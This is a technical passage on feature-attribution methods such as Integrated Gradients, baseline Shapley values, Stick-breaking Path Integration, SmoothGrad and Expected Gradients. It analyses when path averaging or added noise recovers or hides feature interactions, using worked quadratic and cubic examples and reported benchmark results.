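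The zero in the max example is more persistent than those in the squared difference and the signed product. x2 scores zero at every positive input below the crease, including every input within 0.7 of (3,3), whereas in the squared difference any move off the diagonal gives both features non-zero scores. Even a slight bend of the path to one side changes the scores in the squared difference. In the max example, the scores don't change until the path reaches the crease, and bends below the line have no effect.

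In the squared difference, x1's partial derivative is zero along the whole line, as x2's is in the max example, but only the max example has a missed region. In the squared difference, x1 matters immediately to either side of the line, with opposite signs on the two sides. In the max example, x2 matters only in a region some distance from the line, on one side of it.

IG can miss a region of a smooth model in almost the same way. We can replace the maximum with the smooth approximation (1/k)·log(e^(k·x1) + e^(k·(x2 − 1))), which bends more sharply as k increases. With k = 10, IG gives x2 a score of about 0.00014 at (3,3), and the score remains tiny for inputs well below the crease.

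Zhuo and Ge find the zero for x2 counterintuitive, but this is debatable, since lowering x2 from 3 to 0 leaves the output at 3. It can be argued that x2 deserves some credit as a backup, because lowering x1 to 0 reduces the output only to 2, with x2 − 1 now the larger quantity. Zhuo and Ge's own method, which chooses its path from the model's gradients, gives x2 a non-zero score, but it also moves the baseline to (0,1). Moving the baseline would not change the IG scores from (3, 0), because x1 is larger than x2 − 1 at every point after the start of the straight line from (0,1) to (3,3).

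Scores are less reliable when a path enters a region that the straight line misses and the model learned little about. Ward and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on 600 points clustered along the line x1 = x2, then explained some of its classifications using both a version of IG adapted to decision trees and the average over one-at-a-time paths. Both methods gave the two features roughly equal scores. The researchers then retrained the model with extra points scattered over the whole plane. With 100 extra points, the one-at-a-time average gave the first feature more than twice the score of the second at some inputs, and with 200 the ratio reached about 6. The straight-line IG scores changed much less.

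Ward and colleagues recommend the straight line when there is no reason to choose another path, because it usually stays closer to the training data. But the extra points also improved the model's estimate of the true class boundary away from the cluster. The straight-line scores were stable partly because the line did not pass through the region where the model was changing, so their stability can be read either as robustness or as a failure to account for that region.

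### Structure on the line but far from the input

The straight line can also pass through regions that have little relevance to the input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested this using a function of two features with a small bump in its output. They moved the bump around a circle centred on the origin and recorded the scores at (1,1). The bump was always far from (1,1), but the IG scores changed substantially when it crossed the line from the baseline to that input. Murphy and Shrestha call this effect a "shadow", since a bump near the baseline affects the scores of inputs far behind it. Their own method, which averages the model's output over a gradually narrowing spread of inputs, showed the same effect more weakly.

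A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take a bell-shaped bump of height h and standard deviation s, far from both ends of the line from (0,0) to (1,1). If its centre is exactly on the line, each feature's gains on the way up cancel its losses on the way down, and neither score changes. If the centre is a distance d to the side where x1 is larger, x1 gains

½·√(2π)·h·(d/s)·e^(−d²/2s²)

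and x2 loses the same amount. The gain is largest at d = s, where it is about 0.76h. On the other side of the line, x1 loses and x2 gains. As the bump crosses the line, x1's score therefore swings by about 1.5 times the bump's height, while the outputs at the baseline and the input stay the same, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. A bump of the right size could even cancel a feature's other contributions and bring its score to zero.

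The area formula explains why the effect depends on where the line cuts the bump. The mixed second derivative integrates to zero over the whole bump, so paths that go around it on the left and on the right give the same scores. A line through one flank splits the bump into two parts with nonzero integrals of equal size and opposite sign.

Murphy and Shrestha also measured where along the path IG accumulates its scores for ImageNet photographs. Averaged over 100 images, most of the accumulation happened early, far from the image being explained. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the bump test. If the output changes mostly near the baseline, completeness requires the scores to accumulate there. The measurement also used absolute values, so it counted contributions that later cancelled.

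## Averaging scores over many paths

A feature's score depends on the path, so a natural remedy for a misleading zero is to average its scores over many paths. Gradients differ from path to path, so the average might recover an effect that cancels out along a single straight line.

In *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023) argue for averaging scores over many paths in image classifiers. A network of rectified linear units divides its input space into a vast number of small regions and is linear within each one. A path's score for a feature is a weighted sum of the slopes in the regions it crosses. A slightly different path crosses different regions, so its scores can differ a lot. Jeon and colleagues claim that averaging makes the scores less noisy and more reliable. They do not claim that it recovers interactions, and a symmetric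 average cannot recover them for quadratic functions.

### A path and its mirror image

Take any path γ from the baseline b to the input x. Its mirror image is the same path reflected through the midpoint and run in the opposite direction:

γ*(t) = b + x − γ(1 − t).

The mirror image γ* also starts at b and ends at x. If γ moves the features one at a time, γ* moves them in the reverse order. For example, if γ moves x1 and then x2, γ* moves x2 and then x1.

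For the product xᵢ·xⱼ, the partial derivative for feature i is xⱼ, so feature i's score on γ is ∫₀¹ γⱼ·γᵢ′ dt. On the mirror image, bⱼ + xⱼ − γⱼ takes the place of γⱼ, and the score is

(xᵢ − bᵢ)·(bⱼ + xⱼ) − ∫₀¹ γⱼ·γᵢ′ dt.

Adding the two scores cancels the integral, so their mean is (xᵢ − bᵢ)·(bⱼ + xⱼ)/2. This is feature i's displacement times its partial derivative at the midpoint, which is the IG score. The path and its mirror image deviate from the straight line by equal amounts in opposite directions.

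A function of a single feature contributes the same score on every path, so the result holds for any sum of one-feature functions and pairwise products. The baseline Shapley value averages over all orders of the features, and each order can be paired with its reverse. The baseline Shapley value therefore equals IG for these sums.

Ward and colleagues prove this equality with the same pairing but a different calculation. They fill the gap between each one-at-a-time path and the straight line with a strip of triangles, then use Stokes' theorem to write the difference in scores as a sum over the triangles. Reversing the order of the features produces triangles of the same shape but opposite orientation, so the two sums cancel.

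The scores of zero in all three quadratic examples remain zero after averaging. In the squared difference and the signed product, x1's two one-at-a-time scores are equal and opposite. In the selector, x1 scores 1 in the order x2, x1, x3 and −1 in the reverse order. It scores zero in the other four orders because x2 and x3 are equal when x1 moves.

For the squared difference and the signed product, symmetry and completeness together imply that both features score zero. Swapping the features leaves both functions unchanged, and the features have equal values at the baseline and at the input, so symmetry requires equal scores. The output is the same at the baseline and at the input, so completeness requires the scores to add up to zero. The argument covers every method that satisfies the two axioms, whether or not it uses paths.

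When there are too many orders of the features to list, people sample them at random. For the squared difference, the mean over N random orders has a standard error of 1/√N, which is 0.1 with 100 orders. A reader could mistake a nonzero score caused by this sampling error for a contribution that averaging had recovered. Sampling each order together with its reverse removes the error, so even one pair gives a score of exactly zero.

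Averaging can also fail because every path stays on the straight line from the original baseline to the input. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG scores over baselines placed at random points on that line. This average equals a single integral along the line, with the gradient at each point weighted by the probability that the random baseline lies before it. In the squared difference, every gradient on the line is zero, so the score stays at zero. In the signed product, with the baselines spread evenly, x1's score rises to 1/3 because the negative gradients near the original baseline get less weight. The two scores then sum to 2/3, although the output is the same at the original baseline and the input.

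### When averaging helps

Averaging does help with max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3, 3), where IG gives (3, 0) because the straight line never enters the region where the output depends on x2. The two paths that change one feature at a time give (3, 0) and (1, 2). Their average, the baseline Shapley value, is (2, 1), so x2 no longer scores zero.

The whole interaction here lies on a crease on one side of the line. A path on that side can lower x1's score by up to 2, but its mirror image leaves the score unchanged, so the two do not cancel as they do in the quadratic examples.

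If the straight line misses a region, averaging over other paths accounts for that region only to the extent that those paths pass through it. If every path stays close to the straight line, none reaches the crease and the scores remain (3, 0). The credit x2 receives therefore depends on the choice of paths as well as on the function.

### Stick-breaking Path Integration

Jeon and colleagues generate their paths with a random procedure that they call Stick-breaking Path Integration (SPI). It gives each feature its own random schedule for moving from baseline to input:

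1. Take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction. Break a random fraction off what remains, and continue in the same way. A parameter α controls the size of the fractions, which average 1/(1 + α).
2. Give each piece a random time between 0 and 1.
3. At time t, move the feature by the total length of the pieces whose times have passed, as a share of its full displacement.
4. Repeat these steps independently for every feature, which produces one path, and calculate the path attribution scores along it.
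5. Generate many such paths and average the scores.

Suppose a feature's stick breaks into pieces of length 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with times 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. The feature then covers 30% of its displacement at time 0.1, reaches 80% at time 0.6 and reaches 100% at time 0.9.

When α is large, each stick breaks into many tiny pieces, every feature advances almost evenly, and the path approaches the straight line, so SPI approaches IG. When α is close to zero, the first piece is nearly the whole stick. Each feature then moves in a single jump at a random time, so the features change one at a time in a random order. If the calculation follows each jump from start to finish, SPI's average approaches the baseline Shapley value.

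For pairwise products the choice of α makes no difference to the expected score. Let sᵢ(t) be the share of its displacement that feature i has covered by time t, and write dᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ. For the product xᵢ·xⱼ, feature i's score is

dᵢ·bⱼ + dᵢ·dⱼ·∫ sⱼ dsᵢ.

Only the integral ∫ sⱼ dsᵢ depends on the path. The path divides the unit square into two areas, ∫ sⱼ dsᵢ and ∫ sᵢ dsⱼ, which add up to 1. If the schedules are independent draws from the same distribution, the two integrals have the same expected value, which must be ½. The expected score is then dᵢ·(bⱼ + xⱼ)/2, which is again the IG score. The proof doesn't rely on sticks, so it covers any procedure that draws the schedules independently from one distribution.

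### How SPI did in tests

In 2023, Jeon and colleagues tested SPI on three image networks that were already several years old, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in order of score, from highest to lowest. If the scores are good, the network's confidence in the target class should rise early, so a higher result is better. Their deletion test sets pixels to zero in the same order, and a lower result is better.

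| Network | Insertion, IG | Insertion, SPI | Deletion, IG | Deletion, SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.096 | 0.443 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.243 | 0.704 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.158 | 0.515 | 0.038 | 0.018 |

They also ran a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, removing the top 10% of pixels lowered accuracy to 31.0% with SPI's scores and to 39.7% with IG's. With 90% removed, accuracy was 10.9% with SPI and 15.7% with IG. SPI did better than the other five methods in every one of these tests.

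The results show that SPI ranks pixels better by these measures, but not why. The improvement could come from less noise or from paths that enter regions that a single path misses. Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, and nobody knows which pixels in a photograph interact or what their scores should be. The retraining test depends on what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

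The setting that did best in insertion and deletion, α = 10, suggests that averaging over paths helps by reducing noise. With this setting, a feature halfway through its schedule is typically ahead of or behind the straight line by about 15% of its displacement. Averaging over such paths averages the gradient over inputs scattered around the line, which smooths out small, abrupt changes. Larger deviations are rarer. In the max example, a path is above the crease only when x2 is ahead of x1 by at least a third of the full distance, and about 6% of paths meet that condition at the halfway time.

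In Jeon and colleagues' pictures, small values of α gave less noise on the object, but a checkered pattern appeared in the background.

### Cubic functions separate the averages

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the baseline Shapley value and IG agree on products of any number of different features. Their proof expands the gradient along the straight line and integrates each term, which produces the weights in the Shapley formula.

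In a more intuitive proof, each feature jumps from its baseline value to its input value at an independent random time, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The order of the features is then uniformly random, so the expected scores are the baseline Shapley values. At time t, each of the other features has jumped with probability t, so its expected value is its value at time t on the straight line. Because the jumps are independent, the expected value of a product of these features is the product of their expected values. The expected partial derivative at every time is therefore the one that IG uses. The same reasoning applies to SPI at any α.

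For a product of three features, averaging over one order of changing the features and its reverse does not give them equal scores. Take x1·x2·x3, moving from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) one feature at a time. The last feature to change gets the whole output of 1, so the order x1, x2, x3 and its reverse average to (½, 0, ½). Averaging over all six orders gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

The averages differ from IG when a product contains a feature raised to a power above one. Feng and colleagues calculate both methods' scores for x1·x2² with an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting their formulas shows that x1's baseline Shapley value is d1·d2²/6 higher than its IG score, and x2's is lower by the same amount. Halving the distance between baseline and input divides this difference by eight, so the two methods nearly agree when the input is close to the baseline.

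With a baseline of zero, Deng and colleagues show, the Shapley value divides a product equally among the features involved, not by their exponents as IG does. For x1²·x2 at (1,1), the baseline Shapley value is therefore (½, ½), against (⅔, ⅓) from IG. For x1·x2 both give (½, ½). Combining these two products yields functions on which one method gives x1 a score of zero and the other does not:

| Function at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | IG | SPI, α = 10 | Baseline Shapley value |
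|---|---|---|---|
| x1²·x2 − (4/3)·x1·x2 | (0, −0.333) | (−0.015, −0.318) | (−0.167, −0.167) |
| x1²·x2 − x1·x2 | (0.167, −0.167) | (0.152, −0.152) | (0, 0) |

For the function in the top row, x1's partial derivative along the straight line is 2t² − (4/3)·t. It is negative until t = 2/3 and positive afterwards, so the two contributions cancel and x1 scores zero. Averaging over both orders instead gives x1 a score of −1/6.

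In the bottom row, averaging gives a score of zero where IG does not. One-at-a-time scores depend only on the function's values at the corners of the unit square, and x1²·x2 − x1·x2 is zero at all four. If x2 has already moved to 1, the output falls to −¼ as x1 moves from 0 to ½, then rises back to zero as x1 moves to 1, so the two changes cancel within a single step of the path.

The SPI scores come from a short calculation. For x1²·x2, feature x2 is on average at t at time t and moves independently of x1, so x1's expected score is 1 minus the average of x1² over time. With parameter α, this gives

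2/3 − 1/(6·(α + 1)).

When α is close to zero, the score is close to ½, the baseline Shapley value. It rises toward ⅔, the IG score, as α grows. At α = 10, it has risen by ten elevenths of the difference between the two.

Murphy and Shrestha studied another way to move between the two extremes. They divided each feature's change into k equal steps and averaged the scores over all possible orders of the steps. With k = 1, this is the Shapley method. On a function shaped like rings around the origin, the Shapley scores showed a pattern aligned with the axes, which faded as k grew. They note that subdividing requires choosing how to divide each change, which the Shapley method does not.

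Their experiment averaged the model's output over ranges of feature values, but the same subdivision works with a single baseline. With k steps, x1's score for x1²·x2 at (1,1) from (0,0) is 2/3 − 1/(6k). On this term, SPI with α = k − 1 gives the same expected score.

### Linear rules only move the zeros

No fixed average over paths can avoid misleading zeros altogether, however the paths are chosen, because every such average is linear in the model.

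*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* uses the term *ensemble of path methods* for an average over a probability distribution of paths. The distribution may depend on the baseline and the input, but it must be the same for every model. Each path's score is linear in the model, so the average is too. Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity as desirable because attribution forces a function into a linear form, and so should preserve any linear structure the function already has.

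Choose any linear rule. Let p be the score that it gives x1 for x1²·x2 at some input and baseline, and let q be the score that it gives x1 for x1·x2. Now consider the function

h = q·x1²·x2 − p·x1·x2.

By linearity, x1's score for h is q·p − p·q = 0. h depends on x1 unless p and q are both zero. If they are both zero, x1²·x2 itself depends on x1, yet x1's score for it is zero. In either case, x1 has no effect when x2 is 0, so it matters only in combination with x2.

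The proof does not rely on paths, so it also applies to other linear rules. For IG, p = ⅔ and q = ½, and multiplying h by 2 gives the function in the top row of the table. For the baseline Shapley value, p = q = ½, which gives the function in the bottom row. For SPI with α = 10, the function with a zero score is approximately x1²·x2 − 1.303·x1·x2. Changing the averaging method removes some zeros and introduces others.

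This argument does not apply to methods that are not linear in the model, such as those that use the model's gradients to choose a path. The argument based on symmetry and completeness still applies to them, and it requires scores of (0, 0) for the squared difference.

### The spread across paths

The mean doesn't show how much the scores vary between paths. In the squared difference, x1's scores of 1 and −1 have a mean of zero but a standard deviation of 1. For a constant function, every path gives a score of zero, so the standard deviation is also zero. The standard deviation therefore distinguishes these two functions, even though their IG scores are the same.

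The standard deviation of the scores across orders also distinguishes the selector from the plain average (x2 + x3)/2. Over the six orders of the selector, x1 scores 1 once, −1 once and zero four times, so its standard deviation is about 0.58. x2 and x3 each score 1 in half of the orders and zero in the others, so their standard deviations are 0.5. For the plain average, every order gives the same scores, (0, ½, ½), so all the standard deviations are zero.

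For quadratic functions, this signal never misses an interaction between features that change. Let cⱼ = mᵢⱼ·dᵢ·dⱼ be the interaction between features i and j, measured in units of output. On a one-at-a-time path, feature i receives the whole of cⱼ if j has moved before it and none of it otherwise. Over all orders, the variance of feature i's score is

(1/6)·Σⱼ cⱼ² + (1/12)·(Σⱼ cⱼ)².

In the selector, the two interactions of x1 are 1 and −1. They cancel in the second sum, but their squares in the first sum cannot, so the variance is 1/3. The variance is zero only if every cⱼ is zero.

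The spread is useful next to the mean score, as a warning that the score depends on the path. It has no sign, so it does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. It also does not satisfy completeness. In the squared difference, the two standard deviations add up to 2, although the output does not change. The spread does not measure importance either, since both features in the linear model 4·x1 + 2·x2 have a spread of zero, however much they change the output.

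For functions that are not quadratic, one-at-a-time paths can miss an interaction. For x1²·x2 − x1·x2, changing the features in either order gives scores of (0, 0), so the spread is zero, although the straight line gives x1 a score of 1/6. Cheng's theorem rules out an interaction only if the score is the same on every path between every two points. Agreement among the one-at-a-time paths between one baseline and one input is much weaker evidence.

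The spread also depends on how much the paths vary. For the squared difference, x1's score has a standard deviation of about 0.65 over SPI paths with α = 1 and 0.25 with α = 10. Spreads are comparable only if they come from the same distribution of paths.

Jeon and colleagues use the spread in a variant called SPI-P. They treat a feature's scores across paths as draws from a normal distribution and calculate the probability that a score exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of mean scores. A feature with a mean of zero and no spread gets a probability of zero. If the mean is zero but the scores vary, the probability is positive but below one half for any positive threshold. It is about 16% when the threshold is one standard deviation above zero. SPI-P can therefore give some weight to an interacting feature with a mean of zero, but it still ranks that feature below one whose mean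 exceeds the threshold.

In a trained network, some of the path dependence comes from imperfect fitting. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 noisy examples from a sum of five one-feature functions, for which IG and the baseline Shapley value agree exactly. They then fitted a network of rectified linear units to the examples and applied both methods to 100 inputs. The two methods differed slightly because the fitted network contained small interactions absent from the original function. A small spread may therefore correctly reflect interactions in the network without being evidence of interactions in the process that generated the data.

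Feng and colleagues repeated the simulation with a function of eight features whose terms included x1·x2, ½·x3·x4², 2·max(x5, x6) and 1.5·|x7 + x8|. IG and the baseline Shapley value gave several features different scores even on the true function, and fitting a network did not make the differences much larger. They judged the differences modest overall and recommended the baseline Shapley value because it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

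### Paths that leave the training data

One-at-a-time paths reach missed regions by going to the corners of the box between baseline and input, where there may be no training data. This is why the one-at-a-time scores changed so much when Ward and colleagues retrained their decision-tree model with extra points scattered around the original 600.

The 600 points formed two clusters of 300, centred on (0,0) and (1,1). Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.4 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. A one-at-a-time path between the centres passes through (1,0) or (0,1), which lies about 0.71 from the diagonal, or 3.5 standard deviations. The straight line between them stays on the diagonal.

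Ward and colleagues explained 20 points on the diagonal and always took the baselines from the original 600 points, so the changes in the scores came only from retraining the model. With only 25 extra points, the one-at-a-time average began to favour the first feature. The straight-line scores moved in the same direction, but less. Ward and colleagues note that at this stage the one-at-a-time scores depend much more on which points are drawn, because those paths run through the region where the model is uncertain.

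They also explain why the two features at first had nearly equal scores. A decision tree extends a constant value into regions without data, which happened to be reasonable in this case. A model that fits smooth curves might extrapolate much less sensibly, and the one-at-a-time average would include its predictions in those regions.

SPI is a compromise between the two kinds of path. With α = 10, a path between the two centres is typically about 0.15 from the diagonal at its halfway time, which is less than one standard deviation of the data. Because its paths stay this close to the diagonal, SPI evaluates the model mostly where there was training data, but it seldom reaches regions as far away as the corners. With a smaller α, the paths go farther from the diagonal, but the model is again evaluated on unfamiliar inputs.

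One-at-a-time paths suit problems in which a feature is either present or absent, such as a player on a team, while straight-line paths suit quantities that can change gradually. Ward and colleagues therefore do not conclude that one kind of path is always better.

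## Adding noise to the path, the input or the baseline

Stick-breaking paths are random, but they all start at the baseline and end at the input. Other methods randomize the input, the baseline, or the points where they sample the gradient. Papers and software describe all of these as smoothing or averaging, but the methods have different effects on a quadratic function, and some change what the scores explain.

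The second derivatives of a quadratic are constants, so we can collect them in a matrix H. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ = 2qᵢ measures how the partial derivative for feature i changes as feature i moves. The off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ is the interaction between features i and j. For the squared difference, the diagonal entries are 2 and the off-diagonal entries are −2. For the signed product, they are 0 and 1. The selector's diagonal entries are also 0, and x1's interactions with x2 and x3 are 1 and −1.

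An IG score is a displacement times an average partial derivative, and for a quadratic function this derivative is linear in the features. Noise with a mean of zero therefore averages out of the expected score unless it enters both factors and is multiplied by itself.

### Noise between fixed endpoints

Suppose we shift every point of the straight line by random noise, independently for each feature, but leave the baseline and the input in place. The path becomes γ(t) = b + t·(x − b) + ε(t), with ε(0) = ε(1) = 0. On a quadratic, the terms with a single factor of noise average to zero, and what remains of the difference from IG is

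Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·∫ εⱼ dεᵢ.

For j = i, the integral is half the change in εᵢ² between the two ends, which is zero. For any other j, it is the signed area that the wobble encloses, which has a mean of zero when the noise is independent. The expected score is therefore the IG score, so all three scores of zero are still zero on average. This requires the noise to be independent between features. If the wobble in x2 always lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the wobble in x1, every path would circle in the same direction and the areas would add up instead of cancelling.

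Noise can appear to recover a score because of an error in the numerical sum. Suppose a program draws fresh noise of variance σ² at each interior point, takes S steps, and multiplies each step by the gradient at its end, as the usual sum for IG does. The noise at that point then appears in both the step and the gradient, which adds (S − 1)·Hᵢᵢ·σ² to the expected score. The error therefore grows with the number of steps. For the squared difference with σ = 0.1, each feature gets 0.98 with 50 steps and 5.98 with 300, instead of zero. Using the gradient at the start of each step gives the same error with a minus sign. Averaging the gradients at the two ends removes the error, because a quadratic's partial derivative is linear along each segment. A completeness check would reveal the problem, since the scores with 50 steps would add up to 1.96 while the output does not change.

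A different procedure averages the gradient over noisy points around the line but still multiplies by the straight-line displacement. The average gradient equals the gradient of the average output, so this is exactly IG for a smoothed model whose output at x is the mean of f(x + ε). For a quadratic, smoothing only adds the constant ½σ²·Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ, which doesn't change the gradient or the scores.

In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) expand the gradient averaged over Gaussian noise as the original gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, in which the first correction is σ²/2 times a sum of third derivatives. They conclude that adding noise does not smooth the gradient, because the series contains no separate smoothing term. This does not follow, because the series is itself the Taylor expansion of Gaussian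 smoothing. If the gradient oscillates like sin(k·x), the full series multiplies it by e^(−k²σ²/2), which nearly erases fast oscillations and leaves slow ones almost intact.

The corrections that smoothing adds for terms above second order need not change the zero score. Smoothing x1²·x2 adds σ²·x2, so at (1,1) with a baseline of zero, x2's score rises from ⅓ to ⅓ + σ² and x1's stays at ⅔. Smoothing adds the same term to x1²·x2 − (4/3)·x1·x2, for which IG gives x1 a score of zero. This raises x2's score by σ² and leaves x1's at zero.

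Adding noise helps with a region the path misses if the noise is wide enough to reach it. For max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3,3), the smoothed partial derivative for x2 is the probability that the noise moves a point across the crease. With σ = 0.45, which is 15% of each feature's displacement, that probability is about 6% and x2's score rises from 0 to 0.17, compared with its baseline Shapley value of 1. With σ = 0.1, the score stays effectively zero.

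### SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making the heatmaps of image classifiers less speckled. The researchers had noticed that partial derivatives swing sharply when a photograph changes by too little to see. Their method makes noisy copies of the photograph, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the gradients. They had no correct heatmap to compare the results with, so they judged them by eye. A noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

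*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that the averaging step works with any attribution method that uses gradients. Smilkov and colleagues tried it on IG. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) calls the result Smoothed Integrated Gradients and describes it as combining IG's theoretical strength with SmoothGrad's denoising.

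Here the noise moves the end of the path, so it enters both factors. With noise ε on the input and a fixed baseline, the displacement is xᵢ − bᵢ + εᵢ, and the midpoint of the line shifts by ε/2. The midpoint rule then gives an expected score of

IGᵢ + ½·Hᵢᵢ·σ²

when the noise is independent across features and has variance σ². For the squared difference, each feature gets σ² instead of zero. But x1² + x2², which has no interaction, gains exactly the same amount: its scores at (1,1) from (0,0) go from (1, 1) to (1 + σ², 1 + σ²). The extra term comes from each feature's own curvature. The signed product and the selector have no curvature of that kind, so their zeros remain, although both functions consist of little else but interactions.

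The scores add up to the average output over the noisy copies, minus the output at the baseline. For the squared difference, the total is 2σ², because adding separate noise to two equal numbers makes them differ. Any theoretical strength inherited from IG therefore applies to that averaged output.

In practice the change would be hard to see. At a noise level of 15% and a feature range of 1, σ² is 0.0225. A single noisy IG score for the squared difference has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the mean of 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the change. With five copies the standard error is nearly 0.1. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) averages IG over five noisy copies, with five steps each, to keep the computation feasible. The paper studies which words a language model relies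 on when researchers use it to predict a reader's brain activity. Its main results come from plain IG with 20 steps, and the smoothed version serves as a check.

Taking squares before averaging has a much larger effect. The variant VarGrad reports the variance of the scores across noisy copies, and SmoothGrad-Squared reports the mean of their squares. If the underlying score is the gradient of a quadratic, the variance for feature i is σ²·Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ². The squares in this sum cannot cancel, so the variance is positive in each case: 8σ² for each feature of the squared difference, σ² for each feature of the signed product and 2σ² for the selector's x1.

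Like the spread across paths, the variance has no sign and is zero for every feature of a linear model. It is zero there because VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives and not on the gradient at the input, as Seo and colleagues point out. VarGrad also gives each feature of x1² + x2² a value of 4σ², although the two features don't interact.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used the kind of retraining test that Jeon and colleagues used for SPI to compare these variants. Plain IG did worse than choosing pixels at random, and SmoothGrad applied to IG did worse than plain IG. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else on all the datasets. Squaring a single score without averaging was barely better than choosing at random, so the gain came from averaging the squares. This is consistent with positive and negative scores cancelling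 across the noisy copies, but a retraining test cannot confirm that this is the cause.

### Random baselines

With a single fixed baseline, IG gives zero to any feature whose value matches the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a fatal blood sugar level of zero, which scores zero if the baseline is also zero. Expected Gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019), instead averages IG over many baselines drawn from the training data. It repeatedly picks a random baseline and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, and multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. The score is the average of these products.

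Let the baselines have mean μ and covariance matrix C. The noise in the baseline enters the displacement with a minus sign and the midpoint with a plus sign, so for a quadratic the expected score is

(IG score of feature i from baseline μ) − ½·(HC)ᵢᵢ,

where (HC)ᵢᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·Cov(bᵢ, bⱼ). Unlike independent noise on the input, this correction can include interactions, but only between features whose baseline values are correlated.

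For the squared difference at (1,1), with baseline values that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, each feature scores −(1 − ρ). If the two baseline values are independent, both scores are −1. They add up to −2 because the squared difference is 0 at the input and averages 2 over the baselines. If the two values are perfectly correlated, they are equal in every baseline, as they are in the input, and both scores are zero again.

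For the signed product, suppose each baseline value is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, which gives four equally likely baselines. Both features score zero from (−1,−1) and from (1,1), which is the input itself. From (−1,1) and (1,−1), only one feature changes (x1 and x2 respectively), and it gets the whole output change of 2. Each feature's average score is therefore ½. Random baselines remove the zero here because they include comparisons in which only one feature changes, and sensitivity guarantees that feature a non-zero score.

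The selector's x1 still scores zero, averaged over baselines, when every baseline value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It scores −½ from (0,0,1), +½ from (0,1,0), and zero from the other six baselines. The scores now cancel between baselines, whereas on the single line the cancellation happened at every point. Features x2 and x3 get 3/8 and 1/8. These add up to ½, which is the output at the input, 1, minus the average output at the baselines, ½.

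Correlations in the data can make x1's score nonzero even when the function stays the same. If x1 and x2 always have the same value in the baselines while x3 is independent, the baseline (0,1,0) never occurs and x1's score is −1/8.

Averaging IG over random baselines can also give features a score of zero, even when the function has no interaction. For x1² + x2² at (1, 1), IG from the baseline (0, 0) gives (1, 1). Drawing the baseline values independently with mean zero and variance 1 gives average scores of (0, 0), because the square of each input value equals the average square of the baseline values.

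All of these scores are correct, but for a different comparison. Expected Gradients compares the output at the input with the average output over the baselines, rather than with the output at one baseline. A score of −1 for each number in the squared difference means the two numbers are closer together than usual. It does not correct the earlier score of zero, which came from a comparison with (0,0).

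Some applications require the original comparison. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with analysts who have run a forecast twice and need to know which changed inputs account for the difference. According to the paper, a distribution of baselines can represent uncertainty about the first run, but the scores then explain how the second run differs from an expected forecast instead of how it differs from the first run.

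Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmark measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients scored higher on 17 of them, usually by about 2%. On the first measure, Expected Gradients scored 3.731, IG 3.667 and plain gradients 0.096. The reported p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ overstates the evidence because it treats the 18 measures as independent, although many are close variants computed on the same data. The benchmarks test whether a method finds the most important features, but do not isolate features that matter only through interactions.

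#### Baselines close to the input

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also considers baselines scattered around the input, and compares them with SmoothGrad. When the mean baseline is the input, the first term of the formula is zero and the expected score is −½·Hᵢᵢ·σ², the negative of the correction that SmoothGrad adds to IG. The drawback is that both features of the linear model 4·x1 + 2·x2 then get an expected score of zero. SmoothTaylor, which multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy by the displacement back to the input, gives −Hᵢᵢ·σ² for a quadratic, so it also gives every feature of a linear model an expected score of zero. For images, limiting the noise to valid pixel values shifts the mean baseline away from the input for very dark and very bright pixels, so these can get non-zero expected scores.

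*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) argues for nearby baselines on different grounds. It uses the example of a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. From a baseline of zero, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). Yang and colleagues consider this misleading because x1 has three times the effect of x2 around both inputs. Their method groups the training images by the model's outputs and draws baselines from the input's own group. In the example, such baselines give scores in the ratio 3 to 1 if they are, on average, equally far from the input in both features. However, the scores no longer account for how the output rose from zero.

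#### Noise on both ends

Software often combines noisy inputs with random baselines. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) examined a setting of Expected Gradients that adds noise to the input much as SmoothGrad does, and found that it made the explanations less complex and more robust. For a quadratic, with independent noise of variance σ² on the input, the expected score is

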